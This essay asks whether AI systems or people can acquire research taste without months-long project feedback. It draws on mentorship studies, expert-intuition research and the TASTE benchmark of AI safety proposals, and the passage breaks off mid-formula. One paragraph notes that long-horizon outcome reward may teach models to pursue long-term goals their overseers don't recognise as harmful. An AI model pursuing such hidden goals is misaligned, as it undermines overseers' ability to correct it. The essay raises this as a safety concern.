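# Whether research taste can be acquired without long-horizon outcome feedback

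## Research taste and the claim about how it is learned

Research taste is the judgement researchers use to decide which problems, experiments and directions are worth pursuing when no rule gives the answer. Scientists have shared advice about it for decades. AI developers have recently become interested in it too, because AI systems can now run many experiments by themselves and developers want to know whether the systems could also choose the experiments. One view is that this judgement can be learned only from the results of one's own projects, which take months.

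Suppose a machine-learning researcher has time for one of three projects. The data project would test a new way of filtering the text from which a language model (the kind of AI system behind chatbots) learns. The forecasting project would try to predict from a short training run whether a long one will break down. The compression project would shrink a finished model so that it runs on cheaper hardware. The compression project looks most promising because a first trial on a small model went well, but after four months the researcher will find that the savings disappear on models of useful size. Nothing available on the first day proves that the project will fail, though a colleague with good taste might suspect it.

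Choosing among the three is the most visible use of taste, but later decisions require it too. Suppose the researcher picks compression. In the second week, they must choose between polishing the result on the small model and spending a day on a medium-sized one, which would give much better evidence of whether the idea is worth pursuing. By the sixth week, the savings have shrunk with every increase in model size, and the researcher has to decide whether to fix the method or drop it. Strategic taste is the part of research taste used to choose problems and directions, where feedback takes months or years. Tactical taste is used to choose the next experiment or step, where feedback takes minutes to days. Dropping a dead end doesn't fit neatly into either category, since it is a decision about direction based on the results of small experiments.

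Authors define research taste differently. The interpretability researcher Chris Olah, in *Research Taste Exercises* (2021), describes it as roughly the ability to choose good problems. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) also includes choosing what to read and which methods to try. *When AI builds itself*, a 2026 report from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, includes knowing which results to trust and when an approach is a dead end. A learner can have some of these abilities and lack others. Zhong and colleagues froze the literature of four research areas at the end of 2025, had AI agents write more than 90,000 research proposals from it, and compared the proposals with papers that human researchers published in 2026. The agents often chose the same problems as the human researchers, and for similar reasons, but much less often chose the same method or work plan. The eight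 AI researchers and engineers whom Owen interviewed for *Automation of AI R&D* (2024) similarly separated high-level planning of research directions from detailed planning of experiments, and Owen classed the high-level planning as harder to automate.

The phrase "when no rule gives the answer" also matters. In *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) showed ten people a project's goal and results and asked them to choose between two next directions. The project's own authors had recommended one, and the other came from a similar paper. Participants picked the authors' direction in 58 of 95 choices, or 61%. Trehan and Chopra do not treat the authors' direction as the correct answer, and it is hard to see how they could, since researchers have to choose a direction before any reliable short-term measure of success exists. Agreement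 with experts is therefore evidence of taste, and sometimes the only evidence available, but it is not the same as picking the project that works.

### Where a learner's signal comes from

The researcher, or an AI system in the same position, could learn through what machine learning calls supervised learning. The learner receives examples with the right answers and adjusts until its own answers match. The examples could be a thousand old proposals, each labeled with whether the project succeeded. If the answers are an expert's choices, the method is called imitation, and the learner comes to pick what the expert would pick, mistakes included.

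In reinforcement learning, the learner acts, receives a score (the reward), and becomes more likely to repeat whatever preceded a high score. An outcome reward depends only on the result of the task. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a language model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, learned to reason at length from one simple outcome reward. Its responses grew from a few hundred tokens (fragments of words) to ten thousand while its accuracy on a mathematics competition rose. The example comes from *Reinforcement learning agency and taste*, a May 2026 essay by a mathematician and Anthropic Fellow.

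The horizon is the time between an action and the score that depends on it. It is minutes for a competition problem and four months for the compression project. Long horizons make learning hard because hundreds of decisions lead to a single score. From a low score, the researcher can't tell which decision was the mistake, or even whether the problem was the idea or its implementation. The researcher also can't tell from the score how the data and forecasting projects would have gone.

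Some observers concluded from this that reinforcement learning would stall as tasks grew longer. The essay's author thinks they overlooked the learner's internal evaluator, its sense partway through a task of how well the task is going. AlphaZero, a superhuman chess program, has an explicit evaluator, a part of its network that estimates from a position how the game will end. A good evaluator lets a learner use a single outcome at the end of a task to guide every step. Strategic taste looks much like such an evaluator for research projects, and the dispute is over which signals can train it.

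The scores used to train a model need not be outcomes of its own work. Developers often train a reward model to score outputs, then use its scores to train another model. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, a model called Scientific Judge learned to tell which research ideas go on to have impact, as measured by citations. Its scores were then used to train a second model, Scientific Thinker, to propose ideas. Scientific Thinker learned by reinforcement, but nobody had to carry out its proposals and wait for the results. The disagreement about taste is therefore about where the labels and scores come from and how long someone had to wait for them, not about whether the learning is supervised or by reinforcement.

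### The strong claim

The strong claim is that a learner can acquire research taste, especially strategic taste, only from long-horizon outcome feedback, which means carrying out projects that last months and learning from how they turn out. Other signals might speed up this learning, but even together they could not replace it. This claim could be false even if finished projects are the best way to learn taste, or if great scientists need many of them.

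Olah observes that a real test of an idea often takes months, so a researcher gets only a few pieces of feedback on their taste each year (three, if each project takes four months). Olah recommends faster substitutes for this feedback, such as asking a mentor to rate a list of ideas.

*Reinforcement learning agency and taste* comes closest to defending the strong claim. It argues that training shapes only what the learner is causally responsible for. For example, a child who picks a science project, designs the experiment and carries it out develops a taste for what to attack next, while a child who is given a ready-made project learns only to execute. The paper supports this with an experiment by Held and Hein, who raised kittens in pairs. One kitten walked around a chamber while the other rode through the same sights in a gondola, and only the walking kitten developed normal coordination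 of sight and movement.

That is decent evidence for learning by doing but poor evidence about how long the feedback horizon must be, because the walking kitten got its feedback at every step. The essay's argument requires agency, meaning control over one's course before the feedback arrives, and a student who chooses and finishes a two-day project has that. The author also grants that people learn taste from other experts as well as from personal experimentation, and that an external reward only has to anchor the internal evaluator and may be noisy and partial. Oliver Sourbut takes a comparable position in *You can't skip exploration*, which describes taste as a learned feel for the value of information. Sourbut holds that people master it only through experience in the particular domain, but thinks AI systems might pick up some of it from laboratory notes or interviews with researchers.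 Neither author quite holds the strong claim, but it is still worth testing because it makes a definite prediction, while milder versions predict only a difference of degree.

The history of astronomy poses a difficulty for the claim. Introducing an interview with the mathematician Terence Tao in *Kepler, Newton, and the true nature of mathematical discovery*, Patel points out that Copernicus's Sun-centred model, with its circular orbits, was less accurate than Ptolemy's Earth-centred one, and that confirming a correct idea can take decades or even millennia. Astronomers who backed Copernicus early cannot have learned to do so from his eventual vindication. Either they carried over judgement from shorter work or from their teachers, or they were lucky. Patel also concludes that nobody understands the judgement that kept such ideas alive well enough to describe it, let alone build it into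 a reinforcement-learning loop, which should worry the claim's opponents too.

### Four things "without outcome feedback" can mean

People who argue about research taste often misunderstand each other, because learning "without long-horizon outcome feedback" can refer to quite different situations.

Taken literally, "without long-horizon outcome feedback" could mean that the learner gets no information about outcomes from any source. In that case, taste very likely cannot be acquired. Sourbut argues that even the best reasoner in the world would still have to experiment to make new discoveries. But this reading has little bearing on how anyone trains a researcher or a model, because hardly any learner is in that position. Language models have read many papers that report results, and students have heard which famous projects collapsed.

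More often people mean that the learner has only experts' judgements to go on. An adviser ranks the three proposals, putting compression last, and the researcher learns from the ranking without seeing a result. Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog describes a test of this sort, which measures models against experienced safety researchers' preferences between proposals, on the grounds that human judgement has to serve as the ground truth for the hardest-to-verify tasks. The adviser may have watched two compression projects fail. In that case outcomes did shape the lesson, but someone other than the learner spent the months needed to observe them.

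Olah describes substitutes for outcome feedback, such as second-hand judgement, as lower in quality but orders of magnitude more numerous. A rough calculation shows how the greater number could make up for the lower quality. Suppose that half of all ideas succeed and that an adviser's verdict is right 65% of the time, for successes and failures alike. One verdict then carries 1 − H(0.35) ≈ 0.07 bits of information about the outcome, where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), while the outcome itself carries one bit. About fifteen verdicts on different ideas would match one finished project, and an adviser can give that many in an afternoon. The calculation assumes that the errors are independent. If the adviser, or the whole field, consistently overrates the same sort of idea, getting more verdicts only reinforces that error.

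A learner can also study offline outcome labels, the recorded results of other people's finished projects. Our researcher might go through two hundred old compression papers and note which methods survived on larger models. The outcomes are real and took years to arrive, but the learner neither waited for them nor chose the projects. Scientific Judge learned this way. But Trehan and Chopra object that citation counts lag by years and reflect the visibility of authors and venues more than the quality of the research. A project abandoned in its fourth month may also leave no record.

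Finally, the learner may get outcomes of its own, but only from short tasks. For example, the researcher could spend a day on a small version of each project before committing to any. Kanke (2026) defines taste in *rTaste* as the judgement of which questions and experiments are worth pursuing before their outcomes are known, and notes that researchers often exercise it this way, using a small experiment to decide whether a larger study is needed. The learner can choose what to try and gets feedback from real outcomes, but what it learns may not transfer to longer projects. Someone who becomes very good at predicting one-day results has tactical taste, but it is less clear whether they would also have passed over the compression project, whose one-day result was good.

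The strong claim is that none of these is enough. A single learner that gained strategic taste from advisers' rankings, old records or one-day experiments would refute it, but the failure of any one method would not prove it, since a better method might succeed. Success would have to be measured by something other than the training signal. A model that perfectly reproduces its adviser's rankings has learned the adviser's opinions, but to count as having taste it would also have to do well on projects whose results someone later checked.

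### Why the answer matters

Forecasts of how soon AI will automate AI research depend on how research taste is learned. *AI Futures timelines and takeoff model Dec 2025 update* (2025) describes the AI Futures Model, in which AI automates coding first and then research taste, ending with an AI whose taste matches that of the top human researcher. If AI progress then accelerates explosively, the model's developers expect improvements in taste to be the main driver. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, thinks it plausible that scaled-up versions of current systems could automate nearly all AI research if their training included tasks with far longer horizons. If the strong claim holds, this slow kind of training is unavoidable. It need not take as long as a human career, because a thousand copies of a model could each run a four-month project at the same time and pool the lessons, but each project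 would use some of a laboratory's limited computing power.

Others give taste less weight. *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), by the AI evaluator METR, reaches its date by extending current trends, without assuming superhuman taste. Anthropic says it is unclear whether today's training methods can produce the judgement to choose problems, but argues that progress would keep accelerating even if they cannot, since most advances are incremental. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, expects AI systems to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years. Laboratories do not yet seem to let AI choose the direction of research. Kanke cites a 2026 METR assessment of four frontier developers, which found no evidence that any of them relied on AI agents to set research agendas.

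The claim also matters for safety. Some researchers would rather not train models on long-horizon outcome reward, because it may teach the models to pursue long-term goals in ways their overseers don't recognise as harmful. In *MONA* (2025), Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed rewarding each step separately, based on an overseer's opinion of how promising it looks rather than on the eventual result. A model trained this way would have to get its research taste from the overseer's judgement. If the strong claim is true, it could not acquire taste that way, and developers who wanted AI systems to choose research directions would be under pressure to use the long-horizon training that the proposal is meant to avoid.

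## Human researchers: finished projects and mentors' advice

People are the only learners known to acquire research taste, so the strong claim should fit how they acquire it. Experienced researchers have finished many projects, which supports the claim. But they have also spent years taking advice from other researchers, and it is hard to tell how much of their taste came from the projects and how much from the advice.

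### The argument for the claim

The best case for the claim has four premises.

1. The quality of a research direction shows only in the results of pursuing it.
2. Those results take months or years to arrive.
3. Researchers with good judgement got it from such results.
4. Advice and papers pass on only part of that judgement.

If all four hold, a learner who never sees a long project through will lack some of the judgement that experts have.

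The compression project, which took four months to fail, illustrates the first two premises. The premise about experts is plausible because it is hard to name anyone with a reputation for taste who has not finished several projects. As for advice, Oliver Sourbut argues that people usually learn more from trying research than from reading or talking about it, because a description of an experience carries much less information than the experience.

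The first premise is better read as saying that early signs of a project's outcome exist, but nobody can tell which of them to trust without checking them against results. Taken literally, it would make taste impossible, because if nothing visible on the first day had any relation to how a project turns out, taste would have nothing to detect and finished projects could not teach it. Someone other than the learner can do the checking. In *Research Taste Exercises*, Olah suggests paying attention when other people try an idea you have had, and comparing the results with what you expected. Researchers who brainstorm a lot have tens or hundreds of ideas for each one they try, so other people's projects can test many more of their judgements than their own projects can.

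Mentors' advice may well leave something out, but that doesn't show that research taste can be acquired only through long projects. One would also have to show that the missing part is indispensable and that short experiments and old records can't supply it.

Writers who accept parts of this argument tend not to draw its conclusion. In an interview about working at top AI labs without an undergraduate degree, Olah said taste was probably the hardest research skill to develop, but thought a mentor's ratings were the most useful exercise for it. The blog post *AIs being bad at AI research says nothing about acceleration* comes closer to the strong claim in the case of AI. It argues that judging ideas requires sparse results that arrive long after the idea. It predicts that AI companies will respond with reinforcement learning on the whole process from idea to code to experiment to result, but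 says the proper solution would be a conceptual advance in machine learning, which leaves room for a method that needs less waiting.

The most hostile remarks about advice come from two researchers whom Olah quotes. Christian Szegedy blames most of the errors in past work on listening to respected mentors' criticisms. Sergey Gorbunov tells students not to listen to established researchers and to use graduate school to try and fail, though he admits that this advice undermines itself. Both warn against trusting mentors too much, but neither says that taste can come only from finished projects.

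### Mentors as a source of data

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher who often mentors newcomers, explained in detail in 2025 how people can learn taste faster. Nanda compares a researcher's intuition to a neural network that starts out poor and needs a lot of varied data. New researchers get little data from their own projects, so they can either find more elsewhere or learn more from each piece.

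Mentors are the main source of extra data. Nanda calls their answers "supervised data", in contrast to the "slow RL" (reinforcement learning) of doing research oneself. Before asking whether to run experiment A or B, the student predicts what the mentor will say and why. If the mentor says something else, the student works out what knowledge or rule of thumb they lacked, then paraphrases the mentor's reasoning and asks what they have missed. An answer often seems obvious once you have heard it, so committing to a guess first helps the student see where their judgement differs from the mentor's.

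Papers supply data too, but Nanda warns that the sample is biased, since researchers mostly publish what worked. Readers can still guess a paper's methods and results before reading them, as long as they don't assume the authors had a good reason for every choice. Researchers can learn more from their own projects by writing down predictions and later asking whether a failure came from bad luck, poor execution or poor judgement.

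Nanda still expects strategic taste to develop slowly, because feedback on strategic decisions is slow. Even learning whether a change of course was right takes weeks. He therefore advises newcomers to rely on mentors for direction at first, and not to worry if their strategic taste lags behind their tactical taste. But part of taste largely doesn't depend on this slow feedback. Nanda distinguishes gut feeling from explicit knowledge of a field, such as which techniques exist and what they can show, and thinks explicit knowledge is much easier to learn from reading and conversation.

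All this advice comes from experience rather than measurement. In *Practicing AI research*, Jason Wei similarly recalls that working closely with an extremely successful researcher helped develop Wei's own taste, because such people aren't interested in incremental ideas.

Mentors look so useful because they give feedback much more often than finished projects do. As a rough estimate, a researcher who finishes eight projects in five years learns eight times whether a project was a good choice. A student who discusses three decisions with a mentor every week, fifty weeks a year, gets feedback on 750 decisions in the same time. If the mentor is right 65% of the time, as in the earlier calculation, that feedback provides about 49 bits of information about what works, compared with eight bits from the projects.

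But a researcher learns more than one bit from a project. The researcher would learn from the compression project that the savings shrink as models grow, that a day spent on a medium-sized model would have shown this in the second week, and perhaps that they are too easily impressed by first trials. The eight projects would match the 750 verdicts if the researcher learned a little over six yes-or-no lessons from each, which isn't many for several months of work.

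Most of the 750 decisions would also be tactical. If the student raises one question about direction at every tenth meeting, that makes 25 strategic verdicts in five years, which together carry less than two bits. The eight projects would therefore teach more about strategic taste, even if each teaches only one bit. This may be why mentors speed up strategic taste less than one would hope. Olah's exercise is a way to get more strategic verdicts, since a mentor can rate twenty project ideas in one sitting. A student who asked for that every month would have 1,200 ratings after five years.

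Mentors can also be consistently wrong, and Trehan and Chopra found that people often disagree about research directions. Olah sees a lot of truth in Szegedy's complaint about mentors but warns of survivorship bias, since successful researchers can tell stories about ignoring their mentors, while few people collect stories from those who ignored theirs and failed.

### When experience produces good judgement

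Psychologists have studied the same problem in other professions. Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career showing how intuition goes wrong, while Gary Klein studied experts, such as fire commanders, whose intuition worked well. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they tried to settle when professionals' intuitions deserve trust, and to their surprise they mostly agreed. They concluded that skilled intuition requires an environment with valid cues, meaning early signs with a stable relation to what happens later. It also requires enough opportunity to learn those cues through long practice with rapid, unequivocal feedback.

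Tactical taste can meet both conditions. A researcher who runs several small experiments a week soon finds out which ones were informative. Strategic taste meets the feedback condition poorly, because the feedback is slow and ambiguous.

If skilled intuition requires rapid and clear feedback, long projects are among the worst ways to develop it. This helps explain why strategic taste is hard to acquire, but it also casts doubt on the premise that experts got their judgement from the results of long projects. Experts either got much of their strategic taste elsewhere, perhaps from shorter work or from other people's results and advice, or have less of it than they think.

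Kahneman and Klein describe finance professionals and intelligence analysts who get plenty of feedback on short-term tasks, become confident, and carry that confidence over to long-term judgements where their feedback is sparse and ambiguous. They also cite Philip Tetlock's study of long-range political forecasts, in which highly educated experts did no better than untrained newspaper readers. A researcher with excellent tactical taste could be overconfident about research directions in the same way. Nanda notices something similar in newcomers, who generally become confident well before their intuitions are correct.

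Outcome feedback does not always cure overconfidence. As a psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell how each would do. Statistics from the training school showed that his assessments were almost worthless, but he went on feeling just as sure about each new candidate.

A 1992 review by James Shanteau, which Kahneman and Klein discuss, offers some evidence on the other side. It put astronomers, physicists and mathematicians among the professions with expertise, and stockbrokers and personnel selectors among those without it. But people can be expert in one part of their work and poor in another, and a list of professions can't show whether physicists are good at choosing problems or only at solving them.

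Kahneman and Klein also report a case in which experts' judgement was passed on to others, although the experts could not at first explain it. Nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit could detect life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive, but they couldn't say how. Researchers questioned them about specific incidents and identified the cues. Some had not appeared in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. After confirming the cues with nurses at another hospital, researchers built a training programme so that new nurses could start from what experienced nurses had learned from outcomes. The analogy with research is imperfect because blood tests soon showed whether a nurse was right. Someone who interviewed leading scientists about their hunches would have to wait much longer to find out which hunches were worth teaching.

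In a study by Lewis Goldberg, the learners even surpassed the teachers they imitated. Goldberg had 29 clinicians judge whether patients were psychotic or neurotic from the 11 scales of a personality test. He then fitted a simple statistical model to predict each clinician's judgements, without using the patients' true diagnoses. On new cases, the models were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated. Clinicians sometimes judge the same case differently on different days, while each model applied its clinician's usual weighting of the scales every time.

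So a learner trained only on an expert's opinions can outperform the expert. But the model removes only the expert's inconsistency, so it will repeat any mistake the expert makes consistently. Its task was also much simpler than judging research, because every patient was described by the same 11 numbers, and nobody has such a list for research proposals.

The feedback experts receive can mislead them. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who had hunches about which patients would develop typhoid and checked them by feeling the patients' tongues. The hunches came true because he did not wash his hands and infected the patients. Similarly, if the head of a laboratory assigns the best students and the most computing time to the directions they like, those directions will succeed more often whatever their merits. The laboratory head would gain confidence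 from real long-horizon outcomes and pass on poor judgement to their students.

### Students of future prizewinners

If mentors pass on taste, students of better mentors should do better research later in their careers. *Mentorship and protégé success in STEM fields* (Ma, Mukherjee and Uzzi, 2020) looked for this effect in the records of nearly 40,000 scientists in biomedicine, chemistry, mathematics and physics, who published more than a million papers between 1960 and 2017. Good mentors also attract good students, so Ma and colleagues compared mentors who went on to win a scientific prize with mentors who did not, matching them on 11 attributes up to the year of the prize, including citations, number of students and university rank. They reasoned that mentors who looked equally good would attract equally talented students, and the two groups of students did get first jobs at similarly ranked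 universities.

After adjusting for other differences, Ma and colleagues estimated that students of future prizewinners were 2.1 times as likely as other students to win a prize themselves and 1.4 times as likely to be members of the US National Academy of Sciences. For about ten years after graduation, the prizewinners' students averaged fewer citations than the others (28 a year against 37), but they later overtook them. Across both groups, students did best if they worked on different topics from their mentor and wrote only a small share of their papers with that mentor.

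These students therefore don't seem to have succeeded by inheriting a popular topic. Ma and colleagues suggest that they learned tacit knowledge, the kind that is hard to write down, including how to select problems. They offer this only as a possible explanation, since they did not measure what passed from mentor to student. Still, a slow start followed by success on new topics is roughly what one would expect from good strategic taste. Uzzi believes that tacit knowledge passes best face to face, according to Kellogg Insight. If so, papers are a much poorer substitute for experience than mentors are.

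Connections could explain some of the effect. Liénard, Achakulvisut and colleagues (2018), in *Intellectual synthesis in mentorship determines success in academic careers*, note that mentors are thought to give students access to a social network as well as skills and concepts. Undark's *What Matters Most on the Road to Scientific Success?* describes research showing that top scientific honors tend to stay within narrow networks of mentors and trainees. Ma and colleagues partly addressed this by separately examining students who graduated at least ten years before their mentor's prize, and so had time to build their own reputations first. They found nearly the same raw differences. Still, a mentor who becomes famous can help a former student win a prize many years after graduation.

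Another possibility is that some students already had taste when they chose their mentor. *Identification of successful mentoring communities using network-based analysis of mentor–mentee relationships* recounts the sociologist Harriet Zuckerman's interviews with American Nobel laureates. Most had been quite selective about their mentor, and many had worked under someone who also won the prize, generally before either had won. Picking a future laureate from mentors with similar records takes much the same judgement as picking a good project. Matching mentors on their visible records can't rule this possibility out, because the students may have noticed something the records don't show.

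Even if the whole effect came from teaching, it would not refute the strong claim that finished projects are necessary. Students in both groups carried out long projects of their own, so the comparison is between better and worse mentoring among students with similar experience. It counts against the idea that taste comes from finished projects alone. A direct test would need people who had years of good advice but no finished projects, and such people rarely have scientific careers to study.

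### Taste that goes out of date

In Sourbut's model, researchers and teams accumulate taste by observing experiments, directly or indirectly, at a rate that depends on how much they learn from each one. The model gives finished projects no special role. Taste also depreciates, because people forget things and because research moves on to questions where old intuitions no longer apply. Depreciation is slow in steady fields and can be very rapid in AI.

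Sourbut gives the model in words, but a simple equation captures the idea. Let T be a researcher's stock of taste, n the number of projects they observe each year, e the amount they learn from each, and d the fraction of their taste that goes out of date each year. Then

T(next year) = (1 − d) × T(this year) + e × n

and the stock eventually levels off at e × n / d. Take the researcher who finishes eight projects in five years, so that n is 1.6, and count what they learn from one project as one unit. If 30% of their taste goes out of date each year, they have about 4.4 units after five years, and they can never have more than 5.3 however long they continue. Twenty years of experience would be worth hardly more than ten. The 30% is only an illustration, but any steady loss puts a ceiling on what a researcher can learn at a fixed pace.

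The researcher can raise the ceiling by observing more or by learning more from each observation. Long projects supply few observations, and their lessons about direction are partly out of date when they arrive. At the same rate of loss, only about a third of what the researcher learns from a three-year project about the original choice would still apply when the project ended.

Mentors' taste depreciates too, so a mentor who stopped following experiments five years ago would have kept about a sixth of it. Sourbut's model thus supports a weaker version of the claim, in which someone has to keep seeing new results. A student could learn of them through a mentor who still follows experiments closely, though Sourbut would expect the student to learn less from each result than the people who produced it.

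### Ideas accepted before the decisive test

Scientists have sometimes settled on a direction long before any decisive result, which counts against the premise that quality shows only in results. In 1887, Albert Michelson and Edward Morley looked for signs of a wind in the ether, the substance that physicists thought carried light waves, and found none. In a 2026 interview with Patel, the quantum computing pioneer Michael Nielsen points out that their experiment ruled out only some theories of the ether. He adds that Einstein later wasn't sure he had known of their paper when he developed special relativity, though popular accounts often say the result led him to it.

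Michelson first tested for the ether in 1881, was still testing for it in the 1920s, and believed in it until he died. His case shows that decades of feedback from one's own projects don't guarantee good judgement about research direction, although the strong claim is only that such feedback is necessary.

Early support for relativity is a harder case for the claim. According to *Science Progresses Beyond Verification Loops*, a summary of the interview, Hendrik Lorentz had equations that matched those of relativity but explained them as effects of the ether. Most physicists adopted Einstein's version long before experiments could distinguish the two. That became possible only in the 1940s, when physicists studied muons, short-lived particles that cosmic rays create high in the atmosphere. Muons reach the ground because they decay more slowly when moving fast, as relativity predicts. A defender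 of the ether could have explained even this by supposing that motion through the ether slows every process, including decay.

The wait was much longer for heliocentrism. Aristarchus proposed in the third century BC that the Earth goes around the Sun, and critics objected that the stars should then appear to shift over the year. Nobody managed to measure that shift until 1838, long after astronomers had accepted Copernicus's version.

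All of these people had some feedback. Physicists who took up relativity in its first years had solved many shorter problems, and they could see whether the theory simplified their calculations or suggested new work. Historians also pay more attention to early believers who turned out to be right than to those who backed failures for equally good reasons, and many abandoned projects leave no record. Even so, relativity's early supporters judged well over a much longer period than their own projects had lasted. Someone used to projects of a year or two could back a theory whose decisive test was more than thirty years away. If judgement learned from projects lasting years can extend to decades, a learner trained only on experiments lasting days might also develop the judgement it needs for projects lasting months.

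## Imitating experts' preferences between research proposals

An AI system can learn from experts by imitating their choices between research proposals, much as a student learns from a mentor's verdicts. This can teach taste only if those choices contain a consistent signal, and that signal is weak.

### How TASTE collected researchers' judgements

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) is the Anthropic test mentioned earlier, in which AI models predict which of two AI safety proposals an experienced researcher will prefer. Much AI safety research tries to prevent harm from AI systems that don't exist yet, so often no experiment can establish how valuable a proposal is.

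Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, wrote the proposals. It read 93 proposals that researchers had written for a four-month fellowship, inferred what questions might have motivated them, and wrote new proposals to answer such questions. Baig and colleagues filtered these in several rounds, leaving 135 proposals, three for each of 45 questions. Each set out a problem, some research questions, an expected result and a plan of experiments in fewer than 300 words. One filter favoured proposals that resembled the human-written ones, which improved their quality but made them less novel. TASTE therefore gives little evidence about whether anyone can recognise an unusual idea that will work.

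Ten safety researchers, with between six months and four years of experience, scored the proposals as if they were choosing projects for the fellowship. A score of 1 meant a typical language-model idea, and 5 meant an idea worthy of an experienced full-time researcher. They also rated their confidence as weak, medium or strong. Four researchers worked on each question, first alone and then in two pairs. The members of each pair discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. The schedule allowed 90 minutes of solo work and 60 minutes of discussion for every fifteen proposals, or ten minutes per proposal, which is very little time for a decision about four months of work.

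To test whether a judgement was more than personal opinion, Baig and colleagues compared it with the preferences of the other pair, who had not taken part in the discussion. The two sides initially agreed 53% of the time, barely above chance. Discussion alone did not help, as agreement across all confidence levels was 49% afterwards. But when a researcher was strongly confident after the discussion, agreement rose to 68%. Strong confidence before the discussion gave only 59%, and averaging the two partners' original scores gave 57%, so the improvement doesn't seem to come just from pooling two opinions. These figures are rough, because the 68% is based on only about 60 comparisons.

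For the final benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept pairs of proposals that a single, strongly confident researcher had scored at least two points apart, and limited how often any proposal could appear. This left 92 pairs drawn from 50 proposals. They estimate expert accuracy at 77%, the rate at which other researchers' scores matched the confident researcher's choice. The estimate falls to about 70% without the four most frequent proposals, and rises to 83% on the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals. One researcher supplied about 40% of the labels, so a model could do well partly by matching that person's taste.

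The recorded discussions show why the researchers disagreed. An AI model sorted 129 disagreements by their main cause:

| Main cause of the disagreement | Share |
|---|---|
| Different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique will generalise | 23% |
| Different weights on importance, feasibility and novelty | 21% |
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% |
| One researcher did not know of relevant earlier work | 9% |
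| Both researchers found the text confusing | 6% |
| Unclear how far the proposal answered the question | 5% |
| Other reasons | 19% |

Discussion can clear up a misreading or fill a gap in someone's knowledge of the literature. Finished projects could settle disagreements about facts, but not about how much novelty is worth compared with feasibility. A researcher who has seen more results should be right about the facts more often.

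### Noise and shared bias

Low agreement does not make researchers' judgements useless as training data. Suppose that one proposal in every pair really is better, and that two researchers each pick it with probability p, independently of each other. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

and therefore

p = (1 + √(2 × agreement − 1)) / 2.

Researchers who agree 53% of the time, barely more than chance, could still be picking the better proposal about 62% of the time. Agreement of 68% implies that they pick it about 80% of the time.

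Under the same assumptions, a majority vote would need roughly eleven researchers at 0.62 to reach 0.80. Discussion and the confidence filter reached it with far fewer people, but the filter discarded more than four-fifths of the comparisons, and the ones it kept were probably easier to judge.

The calculation also assumes both sides are equally reliable. Baig and colleagues did not filter the checking researchers by confidence, so those researchers may have made more mistakes. If they were right only 70% of the time, the confident judgements would have to be right 95% of the time to produce 68% agreement.

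A more serious problem is that the equation has a second solution. Researchers who were right on 38% of pairs would agree with each other as often as researchers who were right on 62%, so agreement alone isn't enough to tell the two groups apart.

Researchers could pick the better proposal less than half the time on some kinds of proposal if they shared a bias, such as a preference for striking demonstrations. Adding more voters averages out independent errors but doesn't remove a shared bias. If the bias leaves each researcher right on only 40% of the affected pairs, a majority vote of eleven will be right on about 25% of them. Someone would have to compare the researchers' choices with how the projects turned out to discover the bias.

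Adding AI judges may not help either. Trehan and Chopra compared models' choices of the next research direction with those of the papers' authors. The models differed from the authors in some of the same ways, repeatedly favoring scaling up a result or testing how widely it held. A vote among several models could reinforce that preference.

### How well models predicted the judgements

Baig and colleagues tested 19 models, the newest from July 2026. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 matched the researchers' labels on 60% of pairs, narrowly above chance. The others ranged from 41% to 59%, and none was clearly better than chance. With only 92 pairs, each score is uncertain by about ten percentage points, so the ranking of the models is unreliable.

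Comparing the models with the researchers' 77% is not quite fair, because the researchers had discussed the proposals with a partner and the models had not. By the noise equation, if other researchers match the labels 77% of the time, the labels are right about 87% of the time, and a model that matches the labels 60% of the time picks the better proposal about 64% of the time. That is close to the 62% estimated for a researcher's first impression, but the comparison probably favors the model, since the benchmark contains only pairs on which someone had a clear preference.

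Part of the gap arose because the models gave a lot of weight to how closely a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, which the instructions told judges to ignore. Fable 5 scored 69% when the two proposals answered different questions and only 31% when they answered the same one. Hiding the question from five leading models raised their accuracy on same-question pairs by an average of 17 percentage points, though there were only 18 such pairs.

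The models also seemed to weigh the merits of a proposal differently from the researchers. Baig and colleagues asked the same five models which proposal in each pair was more important, more feasible or more novel. The models' novelty ratings correlated moderately with the researchers' preferences (0.36 to 0.51) but had little relation to the models' own preferences, which followed their importance ratings. Those importance ratings were barely related to the researchers' choices. A model may thus be able to recognise a quality that researchers value but give it too little weight when choosing, and examples of researchers' choices could in principle correct this.

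Baig and colleagues put such examples in the prompt. Before judging a pair, the model read researchers' scores, rankings and comments on the proposals for 30 other questions. Adding the examples to the written scoring guide took Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, from 59% to 66%. Claude Opus 5 fell from 51% to 41%, and Fable 5 hardly changed. When the models explained their choices, they often relied on crude rules, such as which techniques a particular researcher tended to like.

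TASTE tests models without training them, so these results don't show that imitation fails. Examples in a prompt leave the model itself unchanged. Baig and colleagues suggest using the benchmark to evaluate training methods. The low scores do suggest that this kind of judgement does not come automatically with general ability. Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol were among the strongest models on tests of practical tasks, yet both scored near chance on TASTE.

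### Training on one researcher's taste

Two other groups have built systems that learn from individual researchers' choices. This differs in aim from training on citations, which reflect a whole community's preferences, or on rubrics, which set out the criteria in advance.

In *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a system to imitate the preferences of seven researchers in quantum algorithms. Each researcher judged 15 pairs of proposals for training and 10 more for testing. Because 15 comparisons are very few, the system starts from a general model of which proposals people prefer and then adjusts it to the individual.

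The system first uses a language model to score each proposal from 0 to 3 on six criteria: generality, novelty, importance, parsimony, depth and algorithmic complexity. To compare proposals A and B, it takes the difference between their scores on each criterion and computes

U = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₆x₆ + adjustments from special rules

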